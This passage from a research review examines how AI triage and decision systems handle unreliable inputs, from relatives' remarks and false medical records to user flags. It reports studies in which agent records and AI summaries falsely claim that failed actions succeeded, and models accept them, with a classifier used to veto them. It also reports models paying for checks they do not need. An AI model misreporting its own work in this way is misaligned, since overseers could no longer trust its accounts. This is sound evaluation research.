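| Original | Explanation and forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | Forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last column covers the four vignettes behind the 52% figure. Under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format, and most of that range came from how the researchers scored the answers. In free text, a typical response to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results advised checking glucose and ketones now, seeing a doctor today, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The researchers instructed two AI judges to score only the main recommendation, so the judges often recorded this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered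 most of them safe.

The wording of the case had a smaller effect. Rewriting the case as a patient's message raised the models' accuracy by 2.6 points when they had to answer with a letter. The rewrites changed layout, vocabulary and tone together, so the result doesn't show which of these matters, or how spelling mistakes affect accuracy. It is also hard to change wording without changing facts. A physician rejected 8 of the 60 rewrites because they had altered the content or the apparent urgency, for example by making a relative the narrator.

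Models also differ in how easily a comment sways them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 16 original conditions on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases without measurements. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma responses and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis responses, and its answers varied most when the family's comment was present. A hospital would have to run such a test on its own model and repeat it after each update.

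### False details in official documents

Playing down symptoms expresses an opinion, which a model can set aside. The junior nurse's invented breathing rate of 18 is harder to discount because it looks like any other measurement in a medical record. Models seem especially likely to accept false statements in such records. Reuters, in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), describes a test of 20 language models by Omar and colleagues, in which mistakes in doctors' discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. The researchers inserted a single false recommendation into each real note, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. The models accepted about 32% of false claims overall and almost 47% of those in the notes, as Open Source For You reports in *Clinical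 Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the source, because the false claims in the notes differed from those on social media. An invented dose may be more plausible than an internet myth. A cleaner test would attach the same false claim to different sources. A hospital that wants to check its own system could use the prompts in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) as a template. These prompts state a false medical claim with no source, with one invented journal article, or with invented experts and guidelines.

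*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even a crude fake prescription with placeholder names swayed some of the image-reading medical models it tested. Social pressure from the user could reverse the models' answers within three turns of conversation.

### When the record contradicts the evidence

A system may have evidence that contradicts a false record. For example, a monitor might show that the coughing man is breathing 26 times a minute while the nurse's note gives 18. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do in a similar conflict, although the records in its experiment came from AI agents rather than people.

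The experiments tested decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing an answer. The models had to decide whether an agent had finished a task on an Android phone, could move on to the next step of a simulated household task, or should buy a product in a simulated shop. The researchers built 1,235 decision points and varied three things at each: whether the record listed the agent's last action, whether it also included a claim of success, and whether the screen or other feedback showed that the action had worked. In one case, the record included a claim that the agent had turned on the Wi-Fi, but the screen showed that it was off. The decision model gave a 65% probability to declaring the task complete.

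When an action had failed but was recorded as successful, the four models tested in all three settings still stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases. The record had a larger average effect than the observation for every model in every setting. On the phone tasks, for example, adding a failed attempt to the record typically made Jev, a commercial model, about ten times as likely to declare the task complete. Changing the screen to show that the attempt had worked made that declaration only about 1.8 times as likely.

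In the phone cases where the record claimed success, the three models that the researchers could inspect ranked a real success above a failure 51% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity did so 74% to 79% of the time, so the models often had the information they needed. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used such a classifier to veto unsupported decisions. In tests with deliberately caused failures, it raised agents' success rates by 18.7 percentage points on household tasks and by about 5 points on shopping and phone tasks. However, it worked reliably only after calibration on examples from the agent it would check.

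More accurate records helped too. The researchers asked another language model to summarise 200 failed phone actions, showing it the screen before and after each one. It wrongly reported that 39% had succeeded. Three decision models declared the task complete 77% to 94% of the time after a false summary, but 26% to 48% of the time after an accurate one. Connecting a monitor to a triage model is therefore not enough to protect patients from a nurse's wrong entry. Before the model judges the case, ordinary software should compare the monitor's reading with the nurse's entry and ask for a new count if they disagree.

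### Whether models weigh who is speaking

A model could give more weight to a report from a reliable person, but only if it has a sound way to judge reliability. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge people when given only a short description of them.

In their game, a chip comes from one of two urns, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip itself, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. The model must work out which urn it is. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to state its own estimate of the participant's reliability. If p is the share of red chips in the mostly red urn and q is the estimated reliability, a report of "red" should multiply the odds of that urn by

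((1 − p) + q(2p − 1)) / (p − q(2p − 1))

When 70% of the chips are red, a report from a perfectly reliable person multiplies the odds by 2.33, the same as a chip the model observes directly. The factor falls to 1.63 at a reliability of 0.8 and to 1 at 0.5, where the report doesn't change the odds.

Arnold and colleagues ran 6,600 sessions with six models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort. They varied only the description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor", "a French participant" or "another participant, who is left-handed". Many models often gave a reliability of exactly 0.5, usually with the explanation that no track record was available for this person. The researchers call this declining to assess the reporter, which is different from mild distrust. Almost no answers fell just above 0.5.

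| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black reporter | Declined, white reporter | Trust when assessed, Black / white | Gap in overall trust, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
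| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

Luna is the clearest example of bias that an audit could miss. In the sessions where it gave an assessment, it gave Black reporters slightly higher trust scores than white ones, so an auditor who dropped the declined sessions would conclude that it favoured Black reporters. Counting declined sessions as 0.5 gives an average trust of 0.69 for Black reporters and 0.78 for white ones. Even the overall average can hide the difference in treatment. Luna declined to assess a Black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%, yet both averaged 0.77.

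The direction of bias differed across models. Terra declined white reporters more often, while Opus never declined but gave Black reporters more trust. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer at all in 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% with a white one. The models also reacted to particular words. Luna mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where it declined someone described as "Black", but none of the explanations in the Spanish version mentioned the equivalent word, "negro".

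The game is artificial, and the participants always sounded unsure, adding phrases such as "for what it's worth". A nurse who states a measurement firmly might get a different response. But the descriptions were irrelevant to anyone's honesty, so a model that reacts to them in the game could also react to them in triage.

### Acting on known reliability

A model with a fair and accurate estimate of someone's reliability can still make a bad decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. The models could accept a partner's work, check it, help the partner or take over. The rules stated how often partners succeed and what each action costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. Each scenario required three decisions, and the share of scenarios in which a model got all three right ranged from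 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one group of scenarios, the models' most common mistake was paying for checks that weren't worth the cost. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 29 of the 32 scenarios where no check was worthwhile, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 26. More than half of all the unnecessary checks could not have improved any later decision, even if they were free. In a hospital, such a model would send a second nurse to recheck patients whose treatment would be the same whatever the nurse found. Some models also skipped useful checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42.

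Sonnet also rarely used ordinary work to learn about a partner. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more than the cheapest one but revealed how well a partner performed. Sol made that choice every time and Sonnet only once. Seven related scenarios offered the same kind of information through a paid audit, and Sonnet bought the audit every time. It consistently paid to learn about a partner only when the option was labelled as a test.

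Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities for their partners in 24 scenarios, but this helped little. GPT-6 Luna, for example, corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. So even a hospital that knows its nurses' error rates should not put them in the prompt and expect a language model to use them well. Ordinary software can calculate the escalation threshold without mistakes, because it takes only simple arithmetic.

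### Measured records and guessed trust

A system that ignores who is reporting will put too much trust in weak reports, such as the novice nurse's, but one that guesses reliability from a description may discount people because of their group, as Luna did.

The effect of discounting a report depends on its content. Suppose 1% of callers with a certain complaint have an emergency, the threshold for escalation is 2.0%, and a patient's son reports a danger sign. If his sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, his report raises the estimated risk to 3.9% and the system escalates. If the system declines to assess him, the estimate stays at 1% and his mother waits. When the estimated risk starts above the threshold and the son reports that all is well, declining to assess him means his mother gets care she may not need. A group whose reports the system often ignores would therefore suffer more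 missed emergencies in some situations and more needless escalations in others.

Telling Luna to be careful or fair made its decisions worse in the urn game. When Arnold and colleagues warned it that reports are not always accurate, the share of Black reporters it declined at low reasoning effort rose from 34% to 72%, and the share of white reporters rose from 13% to 37%. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined 63% to 93% of each group, including participants with no description.

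Showing the model a track record did work. In a longer version of the game, the same participant made 12 reports. After each one, the researchers scored the model's estimate of reliability and then showed the model whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Scoring without showing the truth did not have this effect. Under that condition, Luna declined nearly everyone and stayed at 0.5 for all 12 rounds.

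With the truth available, Luna updated its estimates by Laplace's rule:

estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

A person with 8 true reports out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.75, however they are described. Like the shared priors for new nurses, this method starts everyone with the same prior, here equivalent to one true report and one false one. That prior sets initial reliability at 0.5, so the system treats everyone's first report as uninformative. A prior based on colleagues' records avoids this problem.

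The game revealed the truth after every report, which a hospital can rarely do. A track record can also reflect the biases of the people who check for mistakes. If supervisors look harder for mistakes by agency nurses, those nurses' scores will be unfairly low even though the software never sees a description of them.

Patients and relatives often report only once, so they never build a track record. The system can give them all the same starting reliability, based on checked reports of the same kind, and ask them how they know what they are reporting. Among the Dutch GPs, whether someone had counted breaths or judged them by eye was a useful clue to accuracy, and a son can answer that question as easily as a doctor can. Removing descriptions of the reporter from the prompt also helps, but it doesn't remove every clue to a person's group. A report in the son's own words would still show his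 dialect, and Arnold and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

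## Trials of helping people collect better inputs

A system that can identify a weak report can discount it or send the case to a doctor, but it cannot recover what the reporter left out. Collecting a better report from the start may be cheaper. An organisation can give reporters structured questions, guide them while they take a measurement or an image, reject inputs too poor to use, or let the AI question the patient directly.

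### Structured questions for abdominal pain

A structured form mainly helps prevent omissions. It lists what to ask, so a tired doctor doesn't have to remember, and empty boxes show which questions are still unanswered. The largest early test used a University of Leeds program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The doctor filled in a standard form, and the program used Bayes' theorem to compare the answers with the records of 6,000 earlier patients.

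*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a trial of this at eight British centres with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

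However, the doctors had received other support besides a computer. At four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different kinds of support, which helps separate their effects.

| Support | Right first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback on the doctor's own results | 68% or more at every hospital |

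The form alone improved results by 11 points, about half of the full gain. A case counted as an error if the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis, and the share of such cases fell from 14% to 2%. A form can achieve that without anyone examining the patient better, so some of the improvement may not reflect better examinations. But firm wrong diagnoses also became less common.

Researchers disagreed about how much the computer's advice had mattered. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, and the doctors in 65%. A program that is less accurate than doctors can still help them if it makes different mistakes, but it is unlikely to produce a 20-point gain. Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) credited much of the effect to structured data collection and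 some to feedback. It also criticized poor trial design and selective reporting.

The program had done better at the British centres, where its top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it. Junior doctors, whose accuracy started at 45.6%, could have learned from it. But a later comparison suggests that they didn't need its advice during the consultation. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) followed 12,506 patients at two hospitals. Doctors with the form and live computer advice did better than those with the form alone, but doctors with the form and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well. *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, a talk about the same line of research, attributes most of the benefit to a constant stimulus towards "doing it right".

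These studies are only indirect evidence about inputs, because they measured whether diagnoses were correct, not whether the entries on the form were. A doctor who fills in a form may observe more, or may think harder about the same observations. An AI system that reads the form would benefit only if the doctor observes more.

### Structured questions for sick children

In later trials, researchers watched health workers collect the information. Many countries use Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, a World Health Organization protocol for sick children under five. The health worker first checks for danger signs such as convulsions, then for symptoms such as cough and fever. Electronic versions show these steps on a screen.

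Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024), in *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, had observers sit in on 450 consultations at 18 Tanzanian health facilities. Half of the facilities had received a tablet with the protocol, along with extra tests, training and mentoring. Clinicians at these facilities checked 46.4% of 14 key symptoms and signs, compared with 26.3% at the other facilities. The adjusted difference was 15.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 5 to 25.

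Clinicians could not move on in the tablet until they had answered almost all of these questions. They used the tablet throughout 213 of 225 consultations, but the observers saw them check for convulsions in only 75. At least 138 children therefore had an entry about convulsions that nobody had checked. Tan and colleagues point out that a child who is smiling and playing is unlikely to have danger signs, so many of the unchecked answers were probably right. But clinicians entered the same "no" whether they had asked the mother or glanced at the child.

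In *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025) studied the same software in Rwanda. They observed 188 consultations at the ten health centres whose past data looked most suspicious, so their results reflect the worst cases rather than typical practice. Staff didn't measure the breathing rate of 43% of the children who needed it. They rarely skipped temperature or weight, but measured each badly in about two-thirds of children. They held infrared thermometers at the wrong distance and weighed children in shoes and heavy clothes.

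The software could warn about implausible numbers, but the reception staff wrote their measurements on paper. A nurse typed them in later, so any warning went to someone who had not taken the measurement. Warnings would also have missed most of the errors, because a winter coat adds too little weight to look implausible.

Staff could tick "not feasible" instead of measuring, but some appear to have entered invented values, possibly to avoid having to explain themselves at the next monitoring visit. Karoui and colleagues warn that making it harder to opt out could encourage more false entries. The compulsory field that led the junior nurse to enter 18 posed the same danger.

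Making the measurement easier looks more promising. The tablets had an app that measures breathing rate in about 15 seconds, while counting with a timer takes a minute. Staff measured adequately in 29 of 39 attempts with the app (74%) and 18 of 39 with the timer (46%). Staff chose which method to use, so the more careful workers may have preferred the app.

The layout of the questions matters too. *Electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* (Horwood, Haskins and colleagues, 2024) compared computer and paper versions of the same protocol at 30 clinics in South Africa. One nurse took part at each clinic, and an expert re-examined each of the 291 children.

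| Condition | Classified correctly, computer | Classified correctly, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 36.4% | 67.4% |
| Cough or difficult breathing | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| Anaemia | 98.0% | 59.7% |
| HIV | 69.7% | 36.0% |

The computer required nurses to complete the sections on anaemia and HIV for every child. It showed the questions about fever or cough only if the nurse had marked that symptom as present at the start, so a nurse who failed to mark a symptom never saw the questions about it. This would explain the pattern, though the nurses' poor computer skills may have contributed. Children in the computer group were also about twice as likely to get medicine they didn't need (31.6% compared with 14.4%).

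Decisions can improve a lot even when the inputs improve only a little. The larger Tanzanian trial, *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, covered 44,306 consultations. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations at facilities with the tablet and 70.1% at facilities without it, and children seen at the tablet facilities were no more likely to still be unwell a week later. Tan and colleagues note that the mentoring and performance dashboards concentrated on antibiotics and tablet use rather than on whether clinicians checked each sign. This feedback seems to have improved the things it covered, so a hospital that wants accurate breathing rates should give nurses feedback on how accurately they measure them.

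### Guidance during capture

Live guidance can show a nurse that she is taking a measurement badly, at least for images, which a form that reminds her to take it cannot do. In heart ultrasound, guidance software analyses the picture as the operator moves the probe, shows where to move it next, and records a clip once the picture is good enough.

Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, tested AI guidance for heart ultrasound in New York and Bordeaux. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. They then scanned 240 patients with the guidance, and an expert scanned the same patients without it. Five cardiologists judged the scans without knowing who had made them.

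All 240 of the nurses' scans were good enough to answer the four main questions, such as whether the heart's main pumping chamber was enlarged. But the size of a large vein that carries blood to the heart was readable in only 78.3% of the nurses' scans, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. Of the 2,400 clips the nurses were supposed to record, 2,168 (90%) were of diagnostic quality, compared with 99% for the experts.

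Agreement on whether each of 12 features was normal ranged from 87.1% to 99.6%. High agreement is easy to reach when most patients are normal. If 5% of patients had fluid around the heart, a reader who always answered "no fluid" would agree with a perfect one 95% of the time. The company that makes the software paid for the trial and employs several of its authors.

A multicentre trial of lung scans, *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025), had similar results. With guidance, 98.3% of nonexperts' scans of 176 patients were of diagnostic quality, about the same as for experts. The nonexperts included nurses, medical assistants and respiratory therapists, according to HealthDay's *AI Can Guide Acquisition of Diagnostic-Quality Lung Ultrasound Images* (2025).

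Results were much worse in ordinary rural practice. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, trained ten novices in Australia (nurses, doctors and Aboriginal health workers) through online modules and a day of hands-on teaching. The novices scanned 181 patients with a different company's heart ultrasound software. They got usable pictures from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from near the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in only 81 patients (45%). Wright and colleagues consider the method more suitable for occasional use where no sonographer is available than for routine work.

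Scans after an operator's first ten were more often complete, but this effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between operators. The people who did the most scans may have been better at it to begin with, rather than improving with practice. Larger patients also had worse images, regardless of who did the scan.

Neither heart study included novices working without guidance, so they cannot show how much of the success came from the software. Two small experiments made that comparison. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, had 14 novices and 10 experienced trainees record the same view of the heart with and without AI help, in random order. Only the experienced group's pictures improved with help. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate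 Benefit* reports a similar test on a view of the upper right abdomen. Novices took a median of 85 seconds with help and 53 without it, and the pictures were no better.

However, the review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* cites randomised trials in which guidance made novices faster or improved their heart images. The two small experiments measured the immediate effect of guidance, while the nurses in New York and Bordeaux had practised first. This suggests that guidance works for people who have learned to follow it, and that the nine practice patients may have mattered as much as the half-day course.

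Usable images are also only a step towards better care. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this point about the first trial of nurses using such software, which measured whether experts found the images adequate, not whether patients got the right diagnosis sooner.

### Refusing poor images

Software that can assess the quality of a picture can also reject poor ones. Google tested such a system in Thailand, where nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and a model checked the photographs for eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

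Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied between clinics and some photographs had blurs or dark areas. The system could mark such an image ungradable because the flaw might hide a relevant part of the eye. A clinician used to that clinic's pictures might disagree, which frustrated staff. Under the original rules, every patient with an ungradable image had to see an ophthalmologist. For some, that meant an unnecessary journey, a missed day of work and worry about a disease they might not have. The researchers changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the image and the patient's records before any referral.

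Refusing photographs also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them have eye disease, and the system refuses 200 people's photographs. Older people are more likely to have both eye disease and cloudy lenses, so 40 of the 100 people with disease are among those refused. In the other 800 photographs, the system finds 54 of the 60 people with disease and wrongly flags 37 of the 740 without it.

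| What happens to the 200 refused patients | People with disease found | People without disease referred |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave them out of the count | 54 of 60 (90%) | 37 of 740 (5%) |
| They go home | 54 of 100 (54%) | 37 of 900 (4%) |
| They all see a specialist | 94 of 100 (94%) | 197 of 900 (22%) |
| A second photograph works for half, and the rest see a specialist | 92 of 100 (92%) | 121 of 900 (13%) |

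In general, if c is the share of people with the disease whose images the system accepts, then

overall sensitivity = c × (sensitivity on accepted images) + (1 − c) × (share of refused cases that someone finds another way)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.9 plus 0.4 times the share of cases the clinic finds among the people it couldn't photograph. A study restricted to accepted images reports only the 0.9. Refused patients are also more likely to have the disease (one in five, compared with about one in 13 of the others), so sending them home would be the worst response.

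In the trial by Trost and colleagues, the software recorded about two-thirds of the nurses' clips automatically, and 99.7% of those were of diagnostic quality. When the software could not get a clip that met its standard, the nurse could save the best one so far or record by hand. Only 40.5% of the hand-recorded clips were of diagnostic quality. Counting only the automatic clips would give 99.7% instead of the 90% that the nurses achieved overall.

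The review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a study in which an AI read handheld heart scans from 587 patients with suspected heart failure. The study made no exclusions for poor image quality, and the AI detected only 61% of the patients whose hearts pumped weakly. According to the review, misses are a particular risk when the image is poor.

Even so, a system should refuse a dark photograph rather than guess from it, as long as the patient has somewhere else to go. Refusing causes the least trouble while the patient is still in the chair and the nurse can try again.

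For many reports, though, refusal doesn't help, because a program that can detect a blurred photograph still can't detect that nobody counted the coughing man's breaths. A breathing app could send the system the length of the count along with the rate, which would indicate how good the measurement was.

### Letting the AI ask

All of these remedies still rely on the nurse to pass information from the patient to the model. A hospital could instead have a conversational system take the history, on a tablet in the waiting room or by phone. A system that talked to the coughing man's family would have recorded his daughter's remark about the pills, which the nurse left out. It could ask every patient about confusion, would not get tired at the end of a shift, and would leave a transcript that an auditor could check.

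But without the nurse, patients must describe their own condition, and members of the public often give chatbots incomplete descriptions. The coughing man may not know that he is confused, and no conversation can replace a physical examination. The nurse may also know things no patient would think to mention, such as that this man comes in every winter and has never been confused before, or that two others from his care home arrived the same morning.

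Another problem with the household survey is that a family describing its own roof to a chatbot is applying for money, so it could gain by reporting a leak. A surveyor has nothing to gain from reporting one. Replacing surveyors with the chatbot would save the programme their wages, but it would remove the only people in the process who have no stake in the answers.

Models also tend to ask too few questions, but better instructions largely fixed this for one model in Amazon's simulated consultations. This problem is probably easier to solve than the missing examination. It would make sense for the system to ask about the patient's history, and for the nurse to take measurements, examine the patient and correct anything the system has misinterpreted.

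A fair trial would randomly assign patients to the nurse, the system or both, and have an independent clinician examine all of them. Comparing the system's history only with the nurse's would not reveal a sign that both missed. The trial would also need to record the decision made from each history, since a doctor who reads a fluent AI-taken history may not notice what is missing from it.

### When the training staff leave

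In most of these trials, people had an unusual amount of help. In the abdominal pain study, an on-site research assistant operated the computer instead of the doctor in 30% of the cases where doctors were supposed to get its advice. About 30% of the doctors who answered a survey said the system took too much time when they were busy.

The same system fared badly in another part of England, despite good reports elsewhere. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, Clyma and Lancaster (1993) looked at seven health districts that introduced it on trial in 1987. After 12 months, only two still used it routinely. Interviews pointed to a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help.

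Clinicians also behave differently when they are observed. In Tanzania, they used the tablet in 95% of consultations when a researcher was in the room, but in 76% over the larger trial. They checked for danger signs infrequently even when observed, and may well have done so less often when nobody was watching.

Few of the trials lasted long enough to show whether new habits last. Horwood and colleagues began measuring four months after training, and each nurse in the trial by Trost and colleagues scanned only 30 patients. The large Tanzanian trial ran for 11 months, but mentors visited every two or three months and contacted staff several times a month in between, so it tested continued support rather than whether habits last once support ends. Staff turnover also makes habits harder to maintain. Karoui and colleagues suspect that new workers in Rwanda were using pulse oximeters, which measure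 oxygen in the blood, without having had the training.

Researchers could test whether gains last by withdrawing the mentors and assistants from a random half of the sites and returning a year later. They would need to check a sample of entries against independent examinations, because staff could keep completing forms after they stop taking the measurements.

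## Evidence from user reports in content moderation

A social media platform can't train and mentor the millions of people who flag posts, as a hospital can with its nurses, and those people lose little by flagging carelessly. But a platform often gets several reports on the same post and may hold hundreds of earlier reports from the same user, so it can score how reliable its users are on a larger scale than a hospital could, though some users will try to cheat the scores.

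### What a flag reveals

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can request a correction, called a Community Note, for a post they consider misleading. X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as a reply asking its chatbot Grok whether the post is true. X's paper *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses these signals to sort posts into feeds for AI programs that draft notes. The sorting also uses a score for each requester, based on how that person's earlier requests turned out.

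The smallest feed requires several explicit requests. In June 2026 it held 428 posts a day and covered 24% of the posts that eventually received a published note by a human. The largest feed requires only one indirect sign of doubt. It held 24,389 posts a day and covered 73% of the posts that received such notes. The median post was ten hours old when it reached the smallest feed and three hours old when it reached the largest. Waiting for more flags gives the AI a shorter list with a higher proportion of real problems, but the list arrives later and misses more of them.

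Over a quarter of the posts that received a human-written note never entered even the largest feed, so a lack of flags doesn't show that a post is fine. Perhaps nobody who saw it bothered to report it. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* accuses platforms of designing long, burdensome forms to discourage reports.

A flag proves only that somebody chose to complain. People interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* called flagging a "right" and valued it as a way to express their views, so flags probably reflect dislike as well as rule-breaking. Some interviewees took more care over flagging an account than a post, because the owner might lose the account. A platform should therefore estimate separate error rates for account flags and post flags. The interviewees also heard so little about what happened to their flags that they made up their own theories, which makes it hard for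 them to learn from mistakes.

### Whether flagging skill lasts

*The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) compared the number of flags each Yahoo Answers user sent with the number that proved valid. The correlation was 0.80 for flags on questions and 0.92 for flags on answers. These correlations are not strong evidence that users flag accurately. If every user were right exactly half the time, the correlation would be perfect, because valid flags would rise in proportion to flags sent.

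David Freeman's *Can You Spot the Fakes?* (2017) examined how accurately LinkedIn users identify fake accounts. According to *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018), Freeman found that only a small number of users had good accuracy that lasted over time.

The second condition matters because users can appear skilled when they were only lucky. Suppose 10,000 users each flag five accounts, and every user has a 60% chance of being right on each flag. About 780 will get all five right. If a platform put those 780 on a list of trusted users, they would average only three out of five on their next flags. To measure lasting skill, the platform has to select good reporters using one set of flags and test them on another, with reliable evidence of which accounts were fake.

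An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) had people judge profiles from Facebook and the Chinese network Renren that the researchers already knew to be real or fake, and found it easy to identify a group of consistently accurate testers. The difference in results may be largely because testers judge a whole series of profiles, whereas ordinary users flag only the occasional account they come across and rarely learn whether they were right. Both studies are also dated, since they predate profiles written and illustrated by AI.

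### Learning error rates while choosing what to check

Tschiatschek and colleagues designed an algorithm called Detective for a platform whose experts can check only a few news stories a day. For each user, it estimates the chance of flagging a false story and the chance of flagging a true one. These correspond to the sensitivity and false-alarm rate in Dawid and Skene's method, but here experts supply some of the true answers. A user who scrolls past without reading gets a low chance of flagging anything. One round goes as follows:

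1. *Draw.* For each user, the algorithm draws a pair of rates at random from the range that the user's record makes plausible. A newcomer's draws vary widely, while a user with a long record gets nearly the same rates every time.
2. *Infer.* It treats the drawn rates as correct and uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely each story is to be false, given who flagged it and who saw it without flagging it.
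3. *Rank.* It multiplies that probability by the number of people who would still see the story if it stayed up, and sends the stories with the highest results to the experts.
4. *Act.* The platform removes the stories that the experts find false.
5. *Update.* The algorithm adds the experts' answers to the records of all the users who saw those stories, including those who didn't flag them.

Suppose 20% of stories are false, and two users, Ana and Ben, have seen the same two stories. In this round's draw, Ana flags 60% of false stories and 10% of true ones, and Ben flags 30% and 5%. Only Ana flags the story about a bank, and neither flags the story about a vaccine. The odds that each is false are

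bank: 0.25 × (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.7 / 0.95) = 1.11, or 53%

vaccine: 0.25 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.7 / 0.95) = 0.08, or 8%

If the bank story would reach another 1,000 people and the vaccine story another 10,000, checking the bank story would spare an expected 530 people from a false story, and checking the vaccine story would spare an expected 760. The expert therefore gets the vaccine story, even though it is probably true and nobody flagged it.

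The algorithm must also check some unpromising stories to find out who its good reporters are. Suppose half of all stories are false, and each day Ana and Ben flag different stories but there is time to check only one. The platform knows that Ana is right 51% of the time, and that Ben is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability. An algorithm that uses each reporter's average accuracy rates Ben at 50%, so it always checks Ana's story and never learns which kind of reporter Ben is. Detective instead picks one of the two possibilities for Ben at random. About half the time it picks "always right" and sends his story to the expert, whose answer settles which kind he is.

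Tschiatschek and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an algorithm with one fixed estimate per user can keep losing the same amount every round. Detective's average loss shrinks towards zero, but their proof doesn't rule out this taking extremely long when there are many users.

Detective was tested on a map of friendships among 4,039 real Facebook users, with simulated stories and flags. Each round had 25 new stories, and experts could check five of them. About a third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third 50% and a third 10%. Detective performed almost as well as a version given every user's true error rates. It also kept working when most users were hostile, while a version that gave every user's flags equal weight got worse.

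The result for hostile users is only partly reassuring. The algorithm can learn to reverse the answers of someone who is wrong 90% of the time, which makes that person as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time. But a competent attacker would be honest most of the time, so the algorithm would not learn to reverse their occasional false reports.

### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes manages without experts by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula behind this:

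predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

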